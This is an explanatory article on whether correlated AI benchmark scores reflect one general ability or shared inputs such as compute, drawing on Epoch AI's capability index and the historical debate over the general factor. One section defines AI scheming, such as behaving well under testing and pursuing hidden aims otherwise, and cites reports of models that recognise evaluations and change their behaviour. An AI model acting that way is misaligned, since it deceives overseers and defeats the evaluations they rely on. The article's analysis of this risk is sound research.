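# Common-cause confounding in correlations between AI capability indices and specific skills

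## What a capability index is and why skills rise together

Common-cause confounding occurs when two quantities rise together because a third factor drives both, even though neither affects the other. For example, schoolchildren with larger shoe sizes tend to know more words because they are older. A capability index summarises an AI model's scores on many tests as one number. Newer large models usually beat older ones at mathematics, programming and most other things that researchers test, so the index predicts most of those scores fairly well. One possible explanation is that a single underlying ability improves and raises every skill with it. Another is that newer models share more computing power, better data and improved methods, which raise many separate abilities over the same years. Both explanations fit much the same scores, but they imply different effects on a particular skill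 when the inputs change.

### Basic terms

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines it as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. For example, GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and its metric is the share a model answers correctly. OTIS Mock AIME applies the same metric to competition mathematics, and FrontierMath applies it to much harder problems. A model release is one version of a model that a developer makes available on a given date. The March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 count as two releases.

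Compute is the amount of arithmetic done to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. Training data is the material a model learns from, such as web pages, code and, increasingly, practice tasks that a program can grade.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If models that score high on GSM8K also tend to score high on a programming test, the two scores are positively correlated. If the correlation is zero, a straight-line prediction of one score from the other is no better than guessing the average. A residual is a score minus its predicted value. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of its index, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without extended reasoning) both have an index value of 138.07. Grok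 3 solved 56% of OTIS Mock AIME and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36%. If the prediction from the index were 50% for both, the residuals would be plus 6 and minus 14 percentage points.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It exists because single benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so GSM8K was already too easy to separate it from a somewhat better model, and OTIS Mock AIME was still too hard. A scale that covers several years therefore has to combine easy and difficult tests.

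Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This formula traces an S-shaped curve. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores near 0%, a model far above it scores near 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs between those extremes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. As a model goes from 140 to 150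 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so all three must be estimated from the scores. In the original version, Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, and stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match leaves its predictions unchanged. The zero point and the size of a unit are therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

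Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. The original dataset held 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The models can still be compared because the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap. In Epoch AI's published extract, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a score on GSM8K (17%) but none on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 has a score on FrontierMath (27% at its high reasoning setting) but none on GSM8K. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82% on GSM8K and 4% on OTIS Mock AIME, which puts the second test well above the first in difficulty. GPT-5 has scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, which links those two tests in turn. The fit uses many such links at once, and it put Llama 2 7B at about 98, some 50 points below GPT-5.

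Epoch AI now fits the same curve with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change shifted scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. They also report that the highest score as of November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

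Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark scores alone, without release dates or compute, so its rise from year to year comes from the scores. The method assumes from the start that each model gets a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. The procedure would return one number per model whether one ability or thirty had produced the scores. A close fit is good evidence that the scores move together, but it doesn't show why. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI while being very good in its own field.

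### One ability, or many that rise together

Skills may correlate because one underlying ability drives them all (the single-ability explanation), or because the same inputs, or parallel investments, raise separate abilities (the shared-input explanation). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two imaginary worlds, one for the pure form of each explanation.

In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes its own unrelated work to improve. Developers pay for the work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else, looks like an example from the contingent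 world. Early large language models look more like the deep world, since they learned only to predict the next word of web text and overtook specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in the contingent world and the deep world. In the contingent world, a developer might have one team collecting mathematics problems and another collecting programming tasks, with both budgets growing each year, so that every release is better at both subjects than the last. In the deep world, a developer who only trains a larger model each year could publish an identical table of results. In either case the two sets of scores correlate strongly, and a statistical summary shows one dominant dimension. Epoch AI found such a dimension in its own data, where a single weighted sum of benchmark scores captured about half of all the variation.

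If the worlds leave different traces, those traces should appear in the variation that remains after removing that dominant dimension. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker dimension there. Models that score high on it tend to do well on agentic tasks (acting through software over many steps) and poorly on vision and some advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product, which is roughly what we would expect in the contingent world. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is thin, since the second dimension barely stood out from what random data would produce.

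Epoch AI can recompute a model's index using only the benchmarks from one field. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds this pattern across most generations of Claude, although the math gap had shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the opposite profile for OpenAI's model, which scores 170 in math and 164 in software engineering. That six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the recent pace of the best models, which is 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. So developers' choices do affect a model's balance of skills, but the effect is small compared with the general rise of nearly 50 points since GPT-4.

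These field-by-field figures cannot show whether mathematics or programming has improved faster than general capability over the years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation rescales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This removes any lasting difference in speed between fields, but the figures can still reveal a sudden jump or one family of models overtaking another.

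Epoch AI sees better evidence for the contingent world in the money developers spend on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. Even this is ambiguous, because training on such tasks might also improve performance on others. Epoch AI suggests a more direct test, finding a benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether it correlates with general capability. However, it is hard for outsiders to judge which skills are unusual for a model when they do not know what it was trained on.

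### The causal diagram

The two explanations differ in the route that leads from the inputs to the skills:

```
Single-ability explanation

  inputs ──> one ability ──> mathematics
                        ──> programming
                        ──> situational awareness

Shared-input explanation

  inputs ──> mathematics
  inputs ──> programming
  inputs ──> situational awareness

Inputs: compute, data, methods, developer priorities
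Release date stands in for all of them
```

Release date matters only as a proxy for things that change over time and that outsiders often cannot measure. One is training compute, which Epoch AI estimates grows by a factor of five each year for frontier language models. Methods also improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, though their estimates for different model families range from almost no reduction to a factor of fifty. They also note that compute and algorithms have improved so closely together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Data improves too, and developers' priorities shift as new uses become profitable.

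The shared-input explanation covers two cases. In the first, a single input helps many separate abilities at once, as extra compute may do. In the second, a developer invests in many skills in parallel, buying programming tasks for one and mathematics problems for another, and the skills rise together only because their budgets do. The second case is the contingent world in the strict sense. Mixtures are also possible and seem likely. For example, compute could raise a broad ability while a new set of mathematics problems raises only mathematics.

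Epoch AI calculates the ECI from scores that reflect a model's skills, so the index summarizes those skills and does not cause them. Saying that a model is good at programming because it has a high ECI is like saying that a pupil is good at algebra because they have a high grade average.

### Why the cause matters

An AI schemes when it secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. For example, it might behave well when it thinks it is being tested and act on its own aims when it expects nobody to notice.

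To do this well, a model would need situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in) and strategic reasoning (the ability to plan around what others will do). Some situational awareness already exists. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of the report of the same name, says that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

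People already use the index to forecast other things, so it is tempting to forecast such skills from it too. When the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the research group METR's measure of the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of about 17 weeks, but warned that the forecast does not account for what drives the trend.

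If one ability drives all of these skills, a similar forecast for situational awareness has a good chance of being right. If situational awareness only shares inputs with the skills in the index, the forecast holds only while developers keep changing those inputs in the same proportions. Removing documents about AI testing from the training data might keep situational awareness from rising with the index. Training models to negotiate with each other might make strategic reasoning improve faster than the index.

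Inputs have shifted before, as in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made just beforehand would have underestimated the next year's progress. Skills did not all improve equally. In Epoch AI's data, extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 138 to 142.5 on the index and from 36% to 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test. That is a gain of 42 percentage points on the test, whereas Grok 3 and a version of GPT-5 mini, at 138 and 142 on the index, differed by only 22. If a skill relevant to scheming responded as strongly to a new method as competition mathematics did here, it would improve more than any forecast based on the index would predict.

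## Theory: how shared inputs can produce a general factor

A general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among a set of tests, whatever the cause of that correlation. The dominant dimension Epoch AI found in its benchmark data is an example. Shared inputs can produce such a factor even when the skills have nothing else in common.

### Ten skills and one input

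Suppose that ten skills all depend on one input, such as training compute, and share nothing else. Let *z* be the amount of the input that went into a model and *xᵢ* the model's score on skill *i*, both in standard deviations from the average:

$$x_i = 0.9z + e_i$$

The last term is noise that affects only that skill, such as the effect of a good set of mathematics problems that helps with mathematics alone. If the noise has a variance of 0.19, each score has a variance of 0.9² + 0.19 = 1.

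Each of the 45 pairs of skills shares only the 0.9*z* term, so every pair correlates at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Because the ten skills are interchangeable here, it weights them equally. Its variance is 1 + 9 × 0.81 = 8.29 out of a total of 10, or 83%, and the other nine components account for 1.9% each. A researcher who saw only the scores would find one dominant dimension and no sign of a second.

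The average of the ten scores also works well as a capability index. It correlates at 0.91 with each of the ten skills, and at 0.89 with an eleventh skill that depends on the input in the same way but is not in the average. An index can therefore predict a skill it doesn't include even when no single ability underlies the scores.

That prediction fails when something other than the shared input changes. If a developer buys mathematics problems that raise the mathematics score by one standard deviation, the average rises by 0.1, but the other nine skills don't change.

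Separate inputs can also produce a general factor if they all grow over time. Suppose each skill has its own budget, and all ten budgets grow over the years but are otherwise unrelated. If each budget correlates with release date at 0.95, and each skill correlates with its own budget at 0.95, then each skill correlates with release date at about 0.90. In this scenario, which is Epoch AI's contingent world, any two skills again correlate at about 0.81, as they do with a single shared input.

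### Holding the input constant

A researcher who can measure the shared input can remove its contribution. The usual method is to predict each skill from the input with a straight line and correlate the residuals. The result is the partial correlation. For skills *x* and *y* and a third quantity *z*, it equals

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

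where each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation. In the ten-skill model the top line is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so nothing remains once the input is constant.

How much of the correlation between two skills remains after controlling for a third quantity depends heavily on how closely each skill follows that quantity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a mean correlation of 0.82 across 28 pairs of benchmarks for language models. If two skills correlate at 0.82 and each correlates with release date at 0.8, their partial correlation controlling for date is (0.82 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.50. With the same raw correlation between the skills, but a correlation of 0.9 between each skill and date, the partial correlation is only (0.82 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.05.

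Holding a third quantity constant can also reveal a relationship that the quantity had hidden. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman described a small group of children in which those with sharper senses appeared to be less intelligent. The correlation was −0.39 after he allowed for measurement error. Age was strongly correlated with both traits, at 0.69 and 0.81 in absolute value (the signs must have been opposite for his calculation to work). After he adjusted for age, the correlation between the traits became +0.41. Spearman thought the group too small to establish anything about intelligence, but he concluded that an irrelevant factor can reverse a result and that testing more children would not prevent this.

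### Rising together with no connection

Release date is only a proxy for causes such as compute. The statistician Udny Yule likewise refused to count time itself as a cause when others attributed a correlation to "the time-factor". *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) begins with the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate, which both fell between 1866 and 1911 and correlated at 0.95. Yule imagined an enthusiast explaining that scientific progress had reduced both churchgoing and deaths. He thought this explanation absurd and the correlation a fluke.

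The ordinary test of significance gave odds of many millions to one against such a fluke. That test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before, but a year's death rate is usually close to the previous year's. Successive AI models also violate this assumption, because developers build each model on what worked in the last.

To see how much this matters, Yule generated unrelated series by drawing random numbers between −9 and 9. He then correlated stretches of ten numbers from different series, 600 pairs at a time. With the raw draws, only 4 of the 600 correlations were stronger than 0.8, whether positive or negative. When he turned the draws into running totals, 71 of 600 were that strong in his most careful run. Finally, he made series in which neighbouring steps were also similar, so the series rose or fell smoothly for long periods. Of these 600 correlations, 349 (58%)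 were stronger than 0.8. Yule's series were as likely to fall as to rise, so about half of these strong correlations were negative. Benchmark scores nearly always rise over time, so chance correlations between them would nearly always be positive.

More data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that for some trending processes, the sample correlation seems not to settle on a fixed value as the sample grows, even when the processes are independent.

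Philosophers have used the same kind of example to ask whether every correlation needs a causal explanation. Under Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them independent once it is held fixed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020). Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, offered a counterexample in which sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain both rise for separate local reasons, so they correlate without a common cause.

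Sober's illustration uses eight years of invented figures, which San Pedro, in a reassessment also titled *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reprints:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. They are therefore above average together half of the time, whereas independent quantities would be above average together only a quarter of the time. The ordinary correlation between the two rows is 0.99. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each row reduces it to 0.63, mainly because both happen to jump between the fourth and fifth years. Eight points are too few to distinguish 0.63 from chance. By stipulation there is no deeper link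 between the two quantities, but a researcher who found this much correlation after detrending might still look for one.

San Pedro reviews two replies to Sober, both relevant to benchmarks. Kevin Hoover argues that the figures show only an association in one sample, because a true correlation requires a single probability model covering both quantities, and Sober has not supplied one. Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is real and attributes it to mixing. When a dataset pools two populations, quantities that are independent within each population can be correlated in the whole. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with the existing defences of the principle and proposes a different version, so the philosophical question remains open.

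Steel's mechanism is easy to reproduce with AI models. Suppose an older generation averages 40% on both a mathematics test and a programming test, and a newer generation with the same number of models averages 80% on both. Within each generation, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Pooling the generations gives a correlation of 0.94. Krakauer makes the same point about real benchmark data, where correlations across eras are inflated because early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything.

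AI skills are more closely connected than sea levels and bread prices, because a model's scores all come from the same system and much of its training affects many of them. Sober's case still shows that a large correlation between two rising quantities is very weak evidence of how much they have in common.

### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's dice

The argument over what a general factor means began with Spearman's study of 24 schoolchildren. He tested how well they could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with three people's judgements of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, averaging 0.38. He held that a correlation too large for chance could be taken to "indicate and measure something common to both series". His example was two people whose wealth rises and falls together because they own shares in the same stock. He left it to later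 research to identify the common element in the children's case.

The shares example fits the shared-input explanation at least as well as the single-ability one, because the stock is outside both people and affects each separately. Spearman came to favour a cause inside the person. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, credit him with the idea of a "mental energy" that powers every kind of intellectual task.

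Spearman had a better argument for a single factor than the fact that test scores correlate. Thomson (1916) sets it out in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* before attacking it. If one factor alone connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with that factor. Suppose tests A, B, C and D correlate with the factor at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Then A correlates with C at 0.54 and with D at 0.45, while B correlates with C at 0.48 and with D at 0.40. Both of A's correlations are 1.125 times B's. In a full table of correlations, any two columns have a constant ratio like this, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy.

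Spearman found such patterns in real test scores, and he argued that narrower factors could not produce them. If one factor linked the verbal tests, another the numerical tests and a third the memory tests, correlations would be high within each group and low between groups. Most pairs of columns in the correlation table would then have their high values in different rows, and so would correlate negatively. The smooth gradation in the data seemed to require a factor common to all the tests.

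Thomson saw that this argument assumes the groups do not overlap. He built a counterexample out of dice, in which each die stood for a small ability and a test score was the total of the dice that the test drew on. If two tests share some dice, their expected correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals. For example, one test used 20 dice, another used 21, and they had 5 in common:

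$$r = \frac{5}{\sqrt{20 \times 21}} = 0.244$$

Thomson's full design had ten tests and 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each. The other 36 each belonged to several tests, but never more than five, so there was no general factor. Yet the expected correlations fell steadily from 0.867 to 0.034 across the table, in an almost perfect hierarchy. He compared them with a second design that had a true general factor, in which the same 19 dice counted towards every test. The correlations in the two tables differed by only 0.016 on average. He calculated that telling the designs apart would take more than a thousand test-takers.

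Thomson and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion was the correlation between columns after a correction for sampling error, and a value near 1 was supposed to prove a general factor. The dice scored 1.04 on average, and 1.01 on a stricter version. (Values above 1 are possible because of the correction.)

Thomson had chosen which tests shared which dice rather than assigning them at random, and Spearman objected to this. Thomson replied that he claimed only that such arrangements exist and that Spearman's method cannot detect them. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematical evidence left the question entirely open. The disagreement lasted for decades. *A gaggle of g's*, a review of the dispute, describes it as more a long bombardment by Thomson than a debate. Thomson later developed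 the dice example into a theory that each test samples from a large stock of mental "bonds".

The sampling account has had limited success as a theory of the human mind. Van der Maas and colleagues report three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, although they ought to sample few bonds. Second, some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate more strongly than tests that look alike, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, whereas the loss of shared bonds ought to affect many. These objections are serious problems for the claim that minds work like Thomson's dice. But Spearman's inference from a hierarchy to a general factor still fails, because one counterexample is enough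 to defeat it.

Later supporters of a general factor have other evidence. Krakauer cites findings that general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that the factor predicts performance at school and at work. The first finding is less decisive than it looks, because the ten-skill model produces a similar result. In that model, the average of one set of ten skills correlates at 0.98 with the average of a second set, since both averages are good measures of the same input.

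For language models, the counterpart of Thomson's dice would be the many narrow skills and facts a model learns from its training data. A model that has learned to do long division, read a table and follow a numbered list might use two of these skills on a mathematics test and a different two on a programming test. Krakauer connects the old dispute to AI by distinguishing a general factor that is only a statistical regularity from one that is a real mechanism. Correlated benchmark scores would favour a mechanism if they arose because the models share an architecture and a way of drawing inferences, but only a regularity if they arose because the models learned from much the same text or because later models are simply better.

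### Skills that support one another

There is a third way to get a general factor, with neither a single ability nor a shared input. Van der Maas and colleagues propose that skills help each other to grow. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism and borrow their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

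$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here *xᵢ* is the level of one mental process, *aᵢ* its speed of growth, *Kᵢ* the limit it would reach alone, and *Mᵢⱼ* the help it gets from process *j*. Growth stops when each process equals its own limit plus the help from all the others:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. When they drew each person's limits independently and set all the help between processes (*M*) to zero, the processes did not correlate. When they made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a general factor would, the processes correlated at about 0.5. In the third simulation, they drew the limits independently but set every *M* to 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a model with one common factor fitted the data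 well.

Those correlations arise because a gain in one process spreads to the others through the network. Solving the equations for the third simulation shows that raising one process's limit by 1 raises that process by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. A person with an unusually high limit for memory therefore ends up somewhat better at everything, and so does a person with an unusually high limit for language. These two people may have equal overall scores for different reasons, which could not happen if both scores measured one underlying quantity.

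The result still holds when the amounts of help vary and a few are negative. If help is strong within four groups of processes and weak between them, the simulation produces four narrower factors that correlate with one another, much as human test scores do. In the simplest case, mutualism and a one-factor model imply exactly the same correlations, so correlational data could not distinguish them, however much was collected. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) concludes that if mutualism is right, the general factor is an index without a causal role, and searching for its basis in genes or the brain is useless.

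Something similar could happen in a language model if learning to program helped it learn mathematics faster, and vice versa. Developers could then work on separate skills and still get a general improvement.

### The identification problem

An identification problem arises when different causes would produce the same data, so even perfect measurements could not distinguish them. Partial correlations have this problem in both directions.

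Suppose a real general ability exists and training compute fully determines it. Two models with the same compute then have the same general ability, and any remaining differences between their scores are noise. Adjusting for compute therefore also removes the differences in general ability, and the skills no longer correlate. The correlations would disappear in the same way if there were no general ability and each skill depended on compute separately. Their disappearance therefore cannot show that there was no general ability.

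A correlation that survives the adjustment is just as ambiguous. Perhaps a general ability varies for reasons besides compute, such as better training methods. Perhaps the skills are separate and share a second input that nobody measured, such as the quality of the training data. With suitable numbers, all four possibilities begin from the same correlation of 0.81 between two skills:

| What produces the scores | Correlation before adjusting for compute | Correlation after |
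|---|---|---|
| One ability, fully determined by compute | 0.81 | 0 |
| Separate abilities that share only compute | 0.81 | 0 |
| One ability that also varies for other reasons | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Separate abilities that share compute and an unmeasured input | 0.81 | 0.45 |

In the third row, ability correlates with compute at 0.9, and each score correlates with ability at 0.9. Each score therefore correlates with compute at 0.81, and the formula gives a correlation between scores of (0.81 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.45 after adjusting for compute. In the fourth row, each score is 0.81 times compute plus 0.39 times data quality plus noise, where data quality is unrelated to compute. The formula gives the same result. Mutualism could also leave a correlation after the adjustment, even without a single general ability or a second shared input.

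The unmeasured input may just be the first input, measured badly. Suppose compute is the only input the skills share, as in the second row, but a researcher has to use release date instead. If date and compute correlate at 0.9, each skill correlates with date at 0.81, and the correlation between skills after adjusting for date is again 0.45. The researcher could easily mistake the part of compute that release date doesn't reflect for a general ability.

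Statistics alone cannot rule out a hidden shared input. San Pedro discusses a proof by Gábor Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that hypothetical common causes can always be added to account for every correlation in a finite set of events. The theorem does not guarantee that these causes exist, and San Pedro accepts that critics can fairly ask what they mean physically. In AI, the candidates are at least concrete, such as data quality, training methods and the skill of the research team.

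Deliberately changing one input can provide evidence that correlations cannot. Suppose a developer trains an existing model on extra mathematics problems and nothing else. Programming should improve too if the problems raise a general ability, but stay the same if they raise only a separate mathematical ability. The result could still be ambiguous, because mutualism would also spread the gain to programming, and a gain confined to mathematics might mean only that the model had learned the format of the mathematics test. But because only the mathematics training changed, a later release date or extra compute elsewhere cannot explain an improvement in programming.

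## Correlations across all model releases

The simplest way to study how AI skills relate is to collect scores for every available model, whatever its age, size or developer, and correlate them. This design doesn't hold compute, data or release date constant, so the single-ability and shared-input explanations both predict high correlations. The results still show how strong the pattern is and how much it depends on the choice of models and tests.

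### Epoch AI's correlation matrix

Epoch AI computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its public database. These compare only how two tests order the models. Scores on an easy test level off while scores on a hard test have barely started to rise, so a straight line can fit badly even when both tests rank the models identically.

The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's web page swaps these two figures in one place, but its newsletter gives them in this order. The page also gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, while the newsletter gives 15.) A mathematics test therefore predicts a model's rank on a coding test almost as well as on another mathematics test.

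Some of these correlations rest on very few models, because Epoch AI required only that each pair of benchmarks have five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 by chance about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). The median over more than a hundred pairs is steadier than any single correlation, but the pairs share models, so their errors don't fully cancel. Epoch AI also warns that the models with scores on a given benchmark are not a random selection.

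### Correlations with the index

The same benchmarks correlated even more strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The median was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. However, the index contains these benchmarks, and a high correlation with it follows almost automatically from the correlations between them. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, each test's correlation with the average of all *k* is

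$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}}$$

For 17 tests that correlate at 0.73, this gives √(12.68 / 17) = 0.86. Using 15 tests gives the same answer to two decimal places. Most of the 0.90 therefore follows from the 0.73 correlation between the tests.

The figure exceeds 0.73 for two reasons. First, each test is part of the average, so even 17 unrelated tests would correlate with their own average at 0.24. Second, averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual tests, which makes the average a better measure of what the tests share. The second effect is much larger here, since correlating each test with the average of the other 16 lowers the result only from 0.86 to 0.84.

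The overlap matters more for models with few scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, compared with 41 in Epoch AI's overview, but a model needs only four scores to receive an index value. If four tests correlate with each other at 0.73, each correlates at 0.89 with the average of all four and at 0.81 with the average of the other three. These figures are only a guide because the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, rather than taking a plain average.

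METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is one of the current index's 59 inputs, so using the index to predict time horizons partly means predicting them from themselves. Recomputing the index without that benchmark would remove this overlap, but not any common cause that affects both the index and time horizons.

### Sparse scores over many years

The range of release dates also affects the correlations. The METR results in Epoch AI's data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are similar enough that different tests can rank them differently.

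A simple example shows the size of this effect. Suppose models improve by 14 index points a year, the recent pace of the best ones. Each model also has strengths and weaknesses that are unrelated from test to test, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. If the models' release dates are spread evenly over six years, two tests correlate at 0.96. If all the models come from one year, the correlation falls to 0.40.

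Sparse coverage makes the confounding worse, because two benchmarks may have only a handful of tested models in common, released years apart. Epoch AI gives this as part of the reason METR's time horizons and FrontierMath correlate so highly with other benchmarks, even though current models differ on them.

### Epoch AI's principal components

Epoch AI's principal component analysis, which produced the dominant dimension and the "Claudiness" dimension described earlier, used a somewhat different dataset. It covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the best score on each benchmark.

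Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI had to fill in the missing scores. For example, if a model has no score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the procedure averages the OSWorld scores of the five models with the most similar scores on other benchmarks, giving closer models more weight. Before doing this, it converts each score *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which makes a rise from 98% to 99% count for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%.

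A score filled in this way is a prediction from the model's other scores, so it can't reveal an unexpected strength or weakness. This probably makes the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. It could also exaggerate differences between developers. For example, if the closest matches to a Claude model are other Claude models, the procedure gives it their typical score.

The first component, which captured about half the variance, gave every benchmark a positive weight. The largest was 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hardest tier of FrontierMath had a weight of 0.19. Since the main weights are fairly similar, this component is close to an average of the scores.

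The first component captures half of the variance, which is less than the correlation matrix would suggest. If every pair of 17 tests correlated at 0.73, the first component would capture about 75%. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. The component analysis included tests of video understanding and computer use, whereas the matrix kept only benchmarks with enough models in common.

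The second component's largest positive weights were on The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSUniverse (0.37), another test of computer use. Its largest negative weights were on VideoMME (−0.35), a video test, and VPCT (−0.28), a test of visual physics puzzles. Claude models were at the high end of the component, and the five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4o. The component therefore separates two developers as well as two sets of skills.

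Epoch AI used parallel analysis to find that this component barely stood out from chance. This method generates random data with the same number of models and tests, then measures how large the components get by chance. The later components were consistent with noise.

### One factor, three or eight

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. They found between one and eight factors, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

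In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found a mean correlation between tasks of 0.56. They kept three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factor model fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.70 where researchers usually want at least 0.95, although a second, Bayesian method found a similar division.

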